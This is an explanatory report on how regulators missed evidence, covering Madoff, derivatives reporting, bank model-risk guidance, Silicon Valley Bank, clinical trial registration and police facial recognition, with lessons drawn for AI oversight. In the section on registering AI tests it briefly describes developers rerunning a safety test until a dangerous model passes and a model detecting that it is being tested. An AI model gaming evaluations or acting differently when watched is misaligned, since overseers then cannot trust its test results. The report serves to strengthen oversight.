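In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, confessed to running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme. He had told clients that he was trading shares and options for them, but he was using other clients' deposits to pay for withdrawals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, had been receiving warnings about him for 16 years.

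In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general told a Senate committee what had happened to those warnings. The SEC had received six substantive complaints, including one that listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". It responded with three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff had made the trades he claimed.

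That check was fairly simple. The Depository Trust Company keeps central records of who holds American shares, so its figures would have shown whether Madoff's firm held what his clients' statements listed. In 1992 SEC staff looked at the company's records, but they got them from Madoff. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for trading data but never sent it, because they decided the reply would take too long to review. Another team's assistant director checked with a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades, and it replied that his account showed no activity for the period. The assistant director did not follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

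There is some evidence that the check would have worked at the time, though such clues look more obvious afterwards. Consultants repeated parts of the examinations for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). They compared the trades on a client fund's statements from March 2005 with the volume that Madoff's firm had cleared and settled, and concluded that examiners who did this would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious.

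The SEC also failed to combine what its own offices knew. A team in Washington began examining Madoff in 2004 but did not log the examination in the agency's tracking system. A New York team then opened a nearly identical one. In May 2005, Madoff told the New York team about the first examination. The Washington team sent over its papers, but no summary of its findings or open questions.

Both teams concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its customers' orders. The Washington team did so because its members specialised in how brokers trade. Other SEC staff specialised in investment advisers and would have known to verify the returns and the assets, but nobody asked them. As with NASA's O-rings, division of labour kept people who could have recognised the problem away from the evidence.

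Kotz found no sign that bribery, personal ties or pressure from senior officials had influenced the examinations. Two teams examined the same firm without knowing it. The examination office pointed to its small staff, which may explain why it examined few firms but not this duplication.

The SEC's examinations of Madoff did some harm, because he mentioned them to hesitant investors, who were reassured that the SEC had looked and found no fraud. Several private firms with no power to demand documents had noticed the same red flags and declined to invest with him. An AI auditor who accepts an agency's own figures could do similar harm, because the agency can then cite the audit as proof that its system works.

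The inspector general's office made 37 recommendations, and the examination office accepted them all. Staff were to assess tips within 30 days, start any resulting examination within 60 days, log every examination, and verify a sample of transactions with an independent party. Independent verification would be easy to apply to AI systems too. For example, an auditor checking how many payments a benefits agency stopped after its fraud tool flagged a claim can compare the agency's answer with the paying bank's records.

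### Derivatives that nobody could add up

Supervisors can check with a third party only if it has the records. Before 2008, third parties often had no records of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. One kind, the credit default swap, works much like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named company defaults on its debts. Banks agreed most of these contracts privately instead of on an exchange, and a US law passed in 2000 exempted them from most regulation. Each bank knew its own contracts, but no regulator could see all the banks' contracts together.

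This caused both complacency and panic. The insurer AIG had sold protection on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, and in September 2008 it needed an $85 billion government loan to survive. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed the same week, traders feared that sellers of protection on its debt would owe up to $400 billion. They paid $5.2 billion, because most of the contracts offset one another. A bank that has sold $10 billion of protection and bought $9.5 billion, for example, owes only the difference. The company that ran a voluntary register of these contracts could say in advance that the sum would be small, which shows how useful a central record is in a crisis.

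In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all such contracts to trade repositories, central databases that regulators can search. American reporting began in late 2012 and European reporting in 2014. Regulators also needed to know who was on each side of a contract. If three banks report trades with the same hedge fund and each spells its name differently, the fund looks like three small customers instead of one large one. The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each company or fund, was meant to solve this.

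A trading loss at JPMorgan Chase soon tested the new databases. In early 2012 a trader in the bank's London office had built up positions in credit derivatives so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The bank lost about $6.2 billion. By March 2013 regulators knew the bank, the type of contract and roughly the dates. Yet Scott O'Malia, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most American swaps, said his staff could not find the London Whale in the data they were receiving.

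O'Malia blamed his agency's rules, which told firms what to report but didn't specify the format closely enough. Different repositories recorded the same item differently, so staff couldn't combine their files. Europe had a further problem because both sides had to report each trade, and it could appear as two trades if they gave it different reference numbers. O'Malia's agency introduced standard fields and formats in 2022. The European Union did much the same in 2024, when it also raised the number of fields from 129 to 203.

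The data were of some use before then. Bank of England researchers used European reports to reconstruct how currency derivatives traded in January 2015, when the Swiss central bank suddenly stopped holding down the franc. But they knew which day and currency to study, and finding an unknown danger in millions of reports is much harder.

The investment firm Archegos shows what can happen when reporting is missing. It used swaps to make huge bets on a few shares, spread across several banks that each saw only their own part. When it collapsed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion. Congress had ordered reporting of this kind of swap in 2010, but the SEC's requirement did not take effect until November 2021. Regulators might have missed Archegos even with a database of these swaps, but they had little chance of noticing it without one.

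The easiest lesson to apply to AI is to settle identifiers and formats before collecting any data. Those identifiers include permanent numbers, which some US agencies' AI inventories lack.

### Lists of models

Banks use mathematical models to price investments, approve loans and estimate potential losses. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how to keep these models under control. The *Guidance on Model Risk Management* is usually known as SR 11-7.

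SR 11-7 defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that uses theories or assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates. The inputs could be judgements as long as the output was a quantity. Banks were to keep an inventory of the models they were using, were developing or had recently retired, and to review each model at least once a year, including any bought from a supplier. They were generally to have each model validated by people who had neither built nor used it and had no stake in the result. These people would examine the model's design, monitor how it worked in practice and compare its predictions with what happened.

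These rules would have made the fraud tool at the hypothetical benefits agency much harder to miss. The tool produces a score, so it fits the definition even though it arrived as part of other software. Comparing its predictions with results could also have revealed its low hit rate for lone parents.

The London Whale was also an early test of this guidance, and the result was poor. In January 2012 JPMorgan's London office adopted a new model that roughly halved its estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. The bank's inquiry found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, dividing the change by the average gives about 18%, but dividing it by the sum gives about 9%, which makes the market look half as volatile as it is.

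JPMorgan's model reviewers had approved the model despite knowing about the manual process. They reviewed it while the London office was pressing for a model that would bring it back under its risk limit. Federal Reserve officials had written that effective challenge to a model depends on incentives, competence and influence. Having an inventory and a validation team was not enough to give the reviewers the influence they needed.

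On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps many of the old principles but asks less of banks:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative approach that fits the definition | Only "complex" ones, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
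| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Described as "common industry practice" |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than where the validators sit in the organisation |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

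The regulators also state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the new guidance. The change is limited, because they had already adopted rules saying that guidance is not law, and they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. There was also a case for lighter rules, since a small bank with a few simple models gains little from elaborate validation. But supervisors now have a weaker basis for insisting that a bank keep a list of its models.

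Supervisors' guidance on model risk now covers less generative AI than it did. Under SR 11-7, a chatbot that drafted letters probably wasn't a model, since it produced text, but a language model that scored loan applications probably was. The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) whatever they produce. A bank could therefore replace an old statistical credit score with a language model that does the same job but is harder to validate, and the guidance would no longer apply. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains the exclusion by saying that these technologies are new and changing rapidly, and promises to ask banks how they use them.

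Although the April guidance excludes generative tools, they remain subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to any bank, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that supervisors had begun raising AI in routine examinations. Three months later, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so the playbook could reach many that are too small for the April guidance.

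The OCC announced its own framework for examiners on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers AI that banks use now, which it calls "super intelligence", citing an executive order (OCC, 2026). It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. It suggests that examiners judge a system by what could happen if it fails, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

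That is a better test than asking whether something counts as a model, but examiners can apply it only to systems they know about. The framework sets no new requirements for banks and says only that a complete inventory "may" support good governance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Supervisors had told banks 15 years earlier that they should keep an inventory, so the expectation has weakened while the systems that most need listing have multiplied.

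### Paying for tips

A model list or a trade report contains only what a firm puts there. Employees can reveal what the firm leaves out, but many risk their careers if they do. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to pay whistleblowers. Someone who volunteers original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, and can stay anonymous by using a lawyer. By September 2024 the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including one award of nearly $279 million.

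Some of the best evidence that money encourages whistleblowing predates the programme. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 41% of the cases to light in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the rewards played a part.

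Andrew Call and colleagues found in 2018 that when a whistleblower was involved, regulators began enforcement proceedings over false accounts sooner and penalties were larger. Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward in serious cases, which would explain some of the difference in penalties. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee avoided part of this problem in 2022 by comparing companies for which the 2010 rewards were new with companies whose employees could already earn rewards under state laws. Accounting fraud became less likely in the first group.

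In 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers, arguing that there was no evidence that rewards produced more or better disclosures. That argument is weaker now, because much of the stronger research came later. Their concern about the cost of running such a scheme is better supported. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

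Rewards would probably not have exposed Madoff any sooner. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, kept sending the SEC his detailed complaint with the 30 red flags without a reward. SEC staff turned down his offers of further evidence, and the agency lacked people who understood what he was telling them.

The programme would also be hard to copy for AI. The SEC can pay whistleblowers well because financial penalties are large, but a public agency that misuses a fraud tool may pay no penalty at all. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies but does not pay them. If it did, 30% of its maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, which is poor compensation for ending a career at an AI company.

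### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, collapsed in two days. Its assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it had put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. By the end of 2022 the bonds that the bank planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than it had recorded, a loss almost as large as its total capital of about $16 billion. Both figures were in its public annual report. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion.

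When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which were problems that examiners had already written down and told the bank to fix. That was about three times the average for similar banks, according to a review of the Federal Reserve's conduct that Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, published that April.

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on it until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they had finished. They also began preparing a formal agreement committing the bank to fix other weaknesses, but never completed it. In April 2022, the bank had dealt with a breach of its own risk limit by changing a model to assume that depositors would leave their money in for longer, which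 made the risk look smaller without reducing it.

Barr concluded that supervisors failed to appreciate how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and that they didn't do enough to make it fix the problems they had identified. He attributed the supervisors' slowness partly to a change of policy after 2018. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that the review was the work of one board member and called for an independent one. She had a point, since Barr was reviewing his own institution and blaming a policy he had long opposed, but his opinion of the policy doesn't affect the dates of the supervisors' findings.

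Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to take set steps when a bank's capital falls below certain levels, so that they don't wait too long to act. These rules were not triggered here, because the losses on the bank's bonds did not count against its official capital until it sold them. The bank was therefore officially well capitalised until the week it failed. An automatic trigger depends on the measure behind it, so a similar rule for AI would need a measure that the overseen body can't adjust, such as the number of months a serious finding has stayed open.

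Regulators have since made it harder for examiners to criticise banks and to escalate their criticism. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to abandon these policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Under these policies, an examiner who finds a dangerous AI system may have to spend longer proving the danger before she can tell the bank to act.

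## What did compulsory trial registration change for drug regulators?

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to act on losses the bank had published, whereas drug regulators could be unaware that evidence existed. Regulators license medicines largely on the basis of clinical trials, which usually give some patients the drug and others a placebo or an older treatment. For decades a company could run a trial, dislike the result and leave it in its files. Nobody outside the company could ask for the result without knowing that the trial had taken place.

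### Seroxat and the unpublished trials

Seroxat is the British brand name of paroxetine, an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sells in the United States as Paxil. Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), considered it licensed only for adults, but the official product information said only that use in children was not recommended, because nobody had established that it was safe or effective for them. Doctors could still prescribe it to children. About 7,000 under-18s were taking it when the MHRA learned in 2003 what GSK's trials had found, according to the legal blog Head of Legal.

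Two trials in the mid-1990s failed to show that Seroxat worked in adolescents. In a 1998 memo, company staff wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to say so in the product information, and that they would not send the data to regulators. McGoey quotes the memo in an article published by the London School of Economics (2008). Another internal document recommended publishing a full article on only one of five studies in children, the one with some favourable conclusions, according to The Holmes Report's *GSK faces criticism over Paxil marketing*.

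GSK denied withholding anything improperly. It had run nine trials in children and teenagers over eight years, and said that no single trial had shown a meaningful increase in suicidal thinking or attempts. Medical News Today reports that the MHRA confirmed the increase appeared only when all the data were combined. This is a reasonable defence on the suicide risk. Suppose that in each of nine trials, three of 100 patients on a drug became suicidal and one of 100 on a placebo. The difference in any one trial could easily be chance, but 27 cases against nine across all the trials would be hard to dismiss. However, only GSK had all nine trials and could combine them. The defence also doesn't address the memo, which was about whether the drug worked.

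The MHRA's criminal investigation lasted four and a half years. GSK's staff declined to attend interviews, and the MHRA told the campaigner Fiddaman (2008) that nobody can compel criminal suspects to answer questions. In March 2008 the government announced that prosecutors saw no realistic prospect of a conviction. The investigation had "revealed weaknesses in EU legislation", according to Hansard's *Written Statements* (2008). The MHRA's lawyers thought companies might not have had to report safety information from trials outside a drug's licensed use. Those included Seroxat's trials in children, so the law was weakest for children, the patients doctors knew least about.

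Head of Legal disputes this interpretation, because the European rules separately required companies to report any other information relevant to a medicine's risks and benefits. McGoey and the legal scholar Emily Jackson (2009), in *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data*, refer to "the convenience of legal ambiguity". In her own article, McGoey suggests that the MHRA may avoid prosecuting companies because a court case could draw attention to its earlier mistakes. She notes that the agency had never prosecuted a company for withholding trial data, and that drug companies had paid the full cost of its licensing work since 1989. She adds that this strategic ignorance does not have to be conscious.

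The decision not to prosecute is weak evidence for her theory, because government prosecutors made it, and the MHRA published a report on the case and supported a change in the law. A dispute about doses fits the theory better. In 2003 and 2004 a group of expert advisers found that doses of drugs like Seroxat above 20 milligrams a day worked no better against depression than 20 milligrams. Almost 20,000 people in Britain were taking more. Richard Brook, a member of the group who ran the mental health charity Mind, wanted to tell the public. The MHRA warned him by letter that he could go to prison for up to two years for disclosing commercially protected data. He resigned in protest, and the MHRA later informed doctors. A minister confirmed that the advice on Seroxat came from re-evaluating studies done for its licensing in 1990 (Hansard, 2004). The regulator already had these results, so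 a stronger duty on companies to hand them over would not have helped.

From 29 December 2008, the UK's *Medicines for Human Use (Marketing Authorisations Etc.) Amendment Regulations 2008* required companies to report relevant information from outside the licensed use, including from trials. The regulations also made it an offence not to submit the results of a trial in under-18s within six months of its end, and gave companies until June 2009 to hand over older studies they knew about. These offences implemented a 2006 European regulation, so Britain would probably have introduced them even without the Seroxat case.

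The British changes gave the missing results to the regulator, but not necessarily to doctors or patients. The public gained more from a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, who sued GSK in 2004 under a law against deception and concealment. GSK settled by agreeing to post summaries of studies of all its products online, according to The Pink Sheet's *U.K. declines to prosecute GSK over paroxetine data*.

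### Ketek and the study the regulator already had

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did receive the crucial study of Ketek, an antibiotic made by the company that became Sanofi-Aventis. The dispute was over who had known the study was unreliable.

In 2001, signs of liver damage led the FDA's outside advisers to ask for a large safety study of Ketek before approval. The company enrolled 24,000 patients in five months, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek*. One doctor, Anne Kirkman-Campbell, received $400 per patient and enrolled more than 400, while another site in Gadsden enrolled 12. None of her patients withdrew or lost touch, which is very unusual in such a large group. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007) describes these red flags, among others. A court later convicted Kirkman-Campbell.

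McGoey's *The logic of strategic ignorance* centers on this dispute, in which each side claimed to have known less than the other. The company said it had been unaware of the fraud until after it submitted the study, and that the FDA's criminal investigators had tools it did not have. In 2008 one of its executives told a House subcommittee that an internal review had found significant problems at 10 sites but no evidence of fraud, according to KFF Health News' *Bush Administration Fails To Comply With Subpoena for Documents*. A witness from the ethics board responsible for protecting the patients said she didn't recall talking to Ann Marie Cisneros, who had worked on the study for one of the company's contractors, according to CenterWatch's *Ketek Hearing Winners and Losers*.

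The company's claim depends on the difference between knowing of problems and knowing of fraud. David Ross, who had led the FDA's safety review of Ketek, testified in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Adequacy of FDA to Assure the Safety* (2007) that the company admitted in December 2002 that it had known of "issues" at its largest site and had not told the agency. A company that stops asking questions once it has found "issues" can truthfully deny knowing about fraud.

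By January 2003 FDA reviewers had found serious misconduct in the study, but managers presented the results to the advisers without mentioning it, and the advisers voted for approval. According to The Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*, FDA officials later said they had kept quiet to avoid compromising an investigation and had reviewed the study only for findings that would count against the drug. They also wrote that they had "no intention to deceive" the advisers.

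Protecting an investigation is a good reason not to name a suspect, but the FDA could have left the study out of the meeting. The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley* (2006) describes a report by Senator Chuck Grassley, which says FDA managers dismissed staff concerns about presenting the study. Ross also testified that the FDA used data it knew to be false to reassure the public. If so, it did more with the study than look for signs of harm. His account is one side of a bitter dispute, and neither the company nor the managers who approved Ketek testified at that hearing. Still, the main facts fit McGoey's reading better than the idea that nobody knew. The advisers were the ones who didn't know, because FDA managers had kept them ignorant.

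The FDA approved Ketek in 2004, and American doctors wrote more than five million prescriptions for it over the next three years. In February 2007, the day before the House hearing, the FDA withdrew approval for two of its three uses.

### How registration exposes a missing result

Registration could have exposed the Seroxat trials, though not the fraud in the Ketek study. Researchers enter a trial in a public database before anyone knows its result. They state which drug they are testing, how many patients they will test it on, when they expect to finish, and the primary outcome, which is what they will measure to decide whether the drug works. If the finishing date passes and no result appears, anyone can see that it is missing.

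A complete list of trials can give a very different impression of a drug than the published trials do. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had registered privately with the FDA. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and researchers published 37 of these. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made the drug look effective, and published three as failures. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful, while the FDA knew that the drugs had succeeded in only about half of the 74.

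Registration also makes it harder for researchers to choose a flattering primary outcome after seeing the results. Suppose they take 20 unrelated measurements in a trial of a useless drug, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 40%, so researchers who can pick their primary outcome at the end will often be able to report a benefit that isn't real.

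In 1997 Congress ordered a public registry for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Many companies ignored it or submitted vague entries. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that their journals would not publish unregistered trials. Congress passed a stronger law in 2007.

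| | Journal editors' rule, from July 2005 | US law of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | Those whose authors want to publish in a member journal | Most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, except the earliest stage |
| When to register | Before the first patient enrols | Within 21 days after the first patient enrols |
| Results | No duty to post them | Generally due within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome |
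| Penalty | The journal rejects the paper | Fines of up to $10,000 a day, and loss of federal grants |

The editors' rule quickly increased registration. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. Editors didn't have to investigate anyone, because researchers submitting a paper had to show that they had registered the trial.

### Fewer successful heart trials

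Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease from before and after registration became normal. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

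Registration may have contributed to the fall. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present those findings as the main result, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers had not specified a primary outcome.

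But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the possibility that later trials had compared drugs with more effective treatments, because the share using a placebo hardly changed. They could not rule out that better general care had left less room for a new drug to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study doesn't show cause and effect.

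Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Most of these teams probably registered after their trials were under way, so public registration can't have determined what they planned at the start. It may still have stopped them from changing the primary outcome later. The 8% figure is also low for large trials in general. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, so something particular to these heart trials probably explains part of the fall.

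### Late results and unused fines

Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will report its results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) followed all 4,209 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that were due to report results under the American law between March 2018 and September 2019. Researchers submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%), late for 964, and not at all for the remaining 1,523 (36%). Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

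A sponsor a year late with one trial could owe $3.65 million in fines, at $10,000 a day. But the FDA has to find the trial, write to the sponsor and allow time to comply before it can fine anyone. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Over the next three years it issued only a handful more and fined nobody. The journals' much smaller penalty worked better at getting trials registered because it took no effort to impose, but it did nothing to make sponsors report results.

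Public access partly made up for weak enforcement. DeVito and his colleagues had no official powers, but they could name the overdue trials because the registry lists each trial's completion date and sponsor. Their group runs a website that keeps an updated count. Without the public registry, only the FDA could have known how many results were missing, and it would have had little reason to publicize its failure to collect them.

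Somebody must also compare the published article with the registered plan. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. In 58 of them, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Editors required registration but often didn't check whether researchers had followed the registered plan.

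### Registering an AI test in advance

An agency or AI company could register its tests in the same way. Suppose the invented benefits agency announces that in September it will use 1,000 old claims to test whether being a lone parent changes its fraud tool's results. It promises to publish the result by 1 December and to treat a difference of more than ten flagged claims as a failure. If nothing appears by then, an MP knows what to ask for. If the agency publishes the tool's overall accuracy instead, she can see that it has switched to a different measure. The EU's database of high-risk AI would not help her, because it lists systems rather than planned tests.

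Regulators would find it much harder in AI than in medicine to check that a test was registered before it was run. A drug trial takes months or years and involves doctors, patients and an ethics board, so a company can hardly run one in secret and then register it as new. An AI developer can run many tests in an afternoon on its own computers. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing an unreliable safety test by luck. A company that privately runs the test five times has an 83% chance of at least one pass, and can then register the test and report that pass. An outside tester who kept the questions secret and ran the test once would prevent this. Logs that the company can't edit would also help.

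Publishing the whole plan could spoil some AI tests, since developers can train a model on questions they have seen. The tester could instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file of questions. Changing even one word of the file would produce a different code. When the tester later releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the code to check that they haven't changed.

AI companies also don't need a medical journal's approval, or usually a regulator's licence, to sell their products, but a large customer could apply some of the same pressure. For example, a ministry could refuse to pay for a fraud tool unless the supplier had registered its tests in advance and reported every result, much as Britain ties spending approval to its transparency records. Like the journals' rule, this would take little effort to enforce, because the supplier would have to provide the proof.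 It would do little about models that a company uses only internally.

The results would also go out of date faster. Paroxetine is the same chemical it was in 1990, but a supplier may update its software every month. A registry would have to tie each result to a particular version of the tool and state which changes require a new test.

Registration can't make a result honest or informative. The FDA knew about the Ketek study from the start, but learned how bad the data were only when inspectors visited the sites. An auditor would similarly need to check a sample of the raw outputs from an AI test, and even genuine outputs may be misleading if the model detected that it was being tested.

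Drug companies run trials because they can't sell a new medicine without them. A registry of AI tests would show when a company had promised a test and never reported it, but like California's SB 53, it would miss a company that never planned one. To find such companies, a regulator would need a list of the models in use and a rule about which tests each one requires.

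## How have police oversight bodies been left uninformed, and what fixed it?

Trial registration made it harder for drug companies to hide bad results, but it doesn't ensure that results reach the right overseer. The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing, commissioned independent tests of the software police use to search for faces, and the tests found bias. The data protection regulator learned of the findings more than a year after ministers did.

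### The face search in the Police National Database

The Police National Database pools intelligence from forces across the UK. It includes about 19 million photographs of people in custody, which officers can search with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a CCTV camera or a video doorbell. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, as distinct from live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people walking past. Police run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests.

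The software, from a company called Cognitec, scores how closely each custody photograph resembles the suspect's picture and returns those that score above a threshold. If police lower the threshold, they find more of the people they are looking for but also get more strangers who look similar. A trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check every possible match.

By 2022 the Home Office had signs of bias in the facial recognition software. It had upgraded the software in 2021, and its own tests found seven times as many correct matches. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. In March 2024 the Home Office agreed contracts for independent tests, which the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's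 measurement institute, carried out.

In September 2024 police chiefs learned from the NPL's review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed its order the following month. Wilding and Boffey based this account on internal police documents.

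Forces had a reasonable worry, but the two percentages aren't enough to tell whether they were right. Out of 100 searches, 56 would return a possible match at the lower threshold and 14 at the higher one. If 50 of the 56 and all 14 included the right person, police would lose 36 real suspects and avoid six false leads by using the higher threshold. If only 20 of the 56 and 12 of the 14 did, they would lose eight suspects and avoid 34 false leads. To tell which case was closer to the truth, forces would have had to record whether each match was correct.

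Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, gave that date in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025). The NPL delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it that December, alongside a consultation on new laws for facial recognition.

The report gives false positive rates for searches where the person pictured is not in the database, so any match is wrong. At a lower threshold setting, the software returned a wrong match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

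The Home Office left those rates out of its summary. It acknowledged that, at the setting police used, the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the NPCC then refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police were using, so the public could not tell how closely the published rates matched those in current searches.

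The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, first heard about the bias in the last week of November. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told" despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Hanson later told Parliament that the Home Office had briefed the ICO before publication. Both statements can be true, because the briefing seems to have come about a week before publication, 13 months after ministers knew.

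Local police and crime commissioners, who are elected to hold most forces in England and Wales to account, also objected. Their association complained that people had known of the problem without telling the communities affected, and said policing could not "be left to mark its own homework", according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

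Devolved responsibility, contractors and records law explain little of why oversight bodies were left uninformed. The Home Office bought Cognitec's software for every force, although each force largely decides for itself how to buy and use AI (New Statesman, 2026). The NPL had measured how well the software worked, and its findings were on file. The Home Office could also share data about the database with an overseer, and did so in December 2024, when it gave the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner the number of face searches by several forces, according to the Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025).

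The NPCC had thought the early findings firm enough to change the threshold, and the Home Office had the final report for seven months before the ICO heard of it. An official might reasonably wait for a final report before alarming a regulator, but that does not explain those seven months. This looks more like secrecy than a structured blind spot, although there is no evidence that anyone decided to keep the findings from the ICO. Regular meetings help a regulator only if the other side raises the subject. A rule that any test showing significant bias must be reported to the ICO within 30 days would have been more useful than another year of meetings.

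### Thirteen agencies that could not say

The Home Office knew what information it had not passed on. But when GAO, Congress's auditor, asked American agencies about facial recognition, many did not know which systems their own staff were using.

GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and all 14 had used systems owned by state or local bodies or by private companies such as Clearview AI, which searches photographs from the public internet. Only ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, had a way to track which outside systems its staff used, and it was still compiling a list of approved systems.

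One agency had to poll its field staff, who answered from memory, and it could not promise that the answer was complete. Another told GAO that its employees did not use outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one such system.

Some agencies didn't think it was their job to track these systems. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told GAO that they didn't do so because they did not own the systems, and the Postal Inspection Service said that the owner was responsible for governing their use. But a state police department does not answer to Congress for what a federal agent does on its system.

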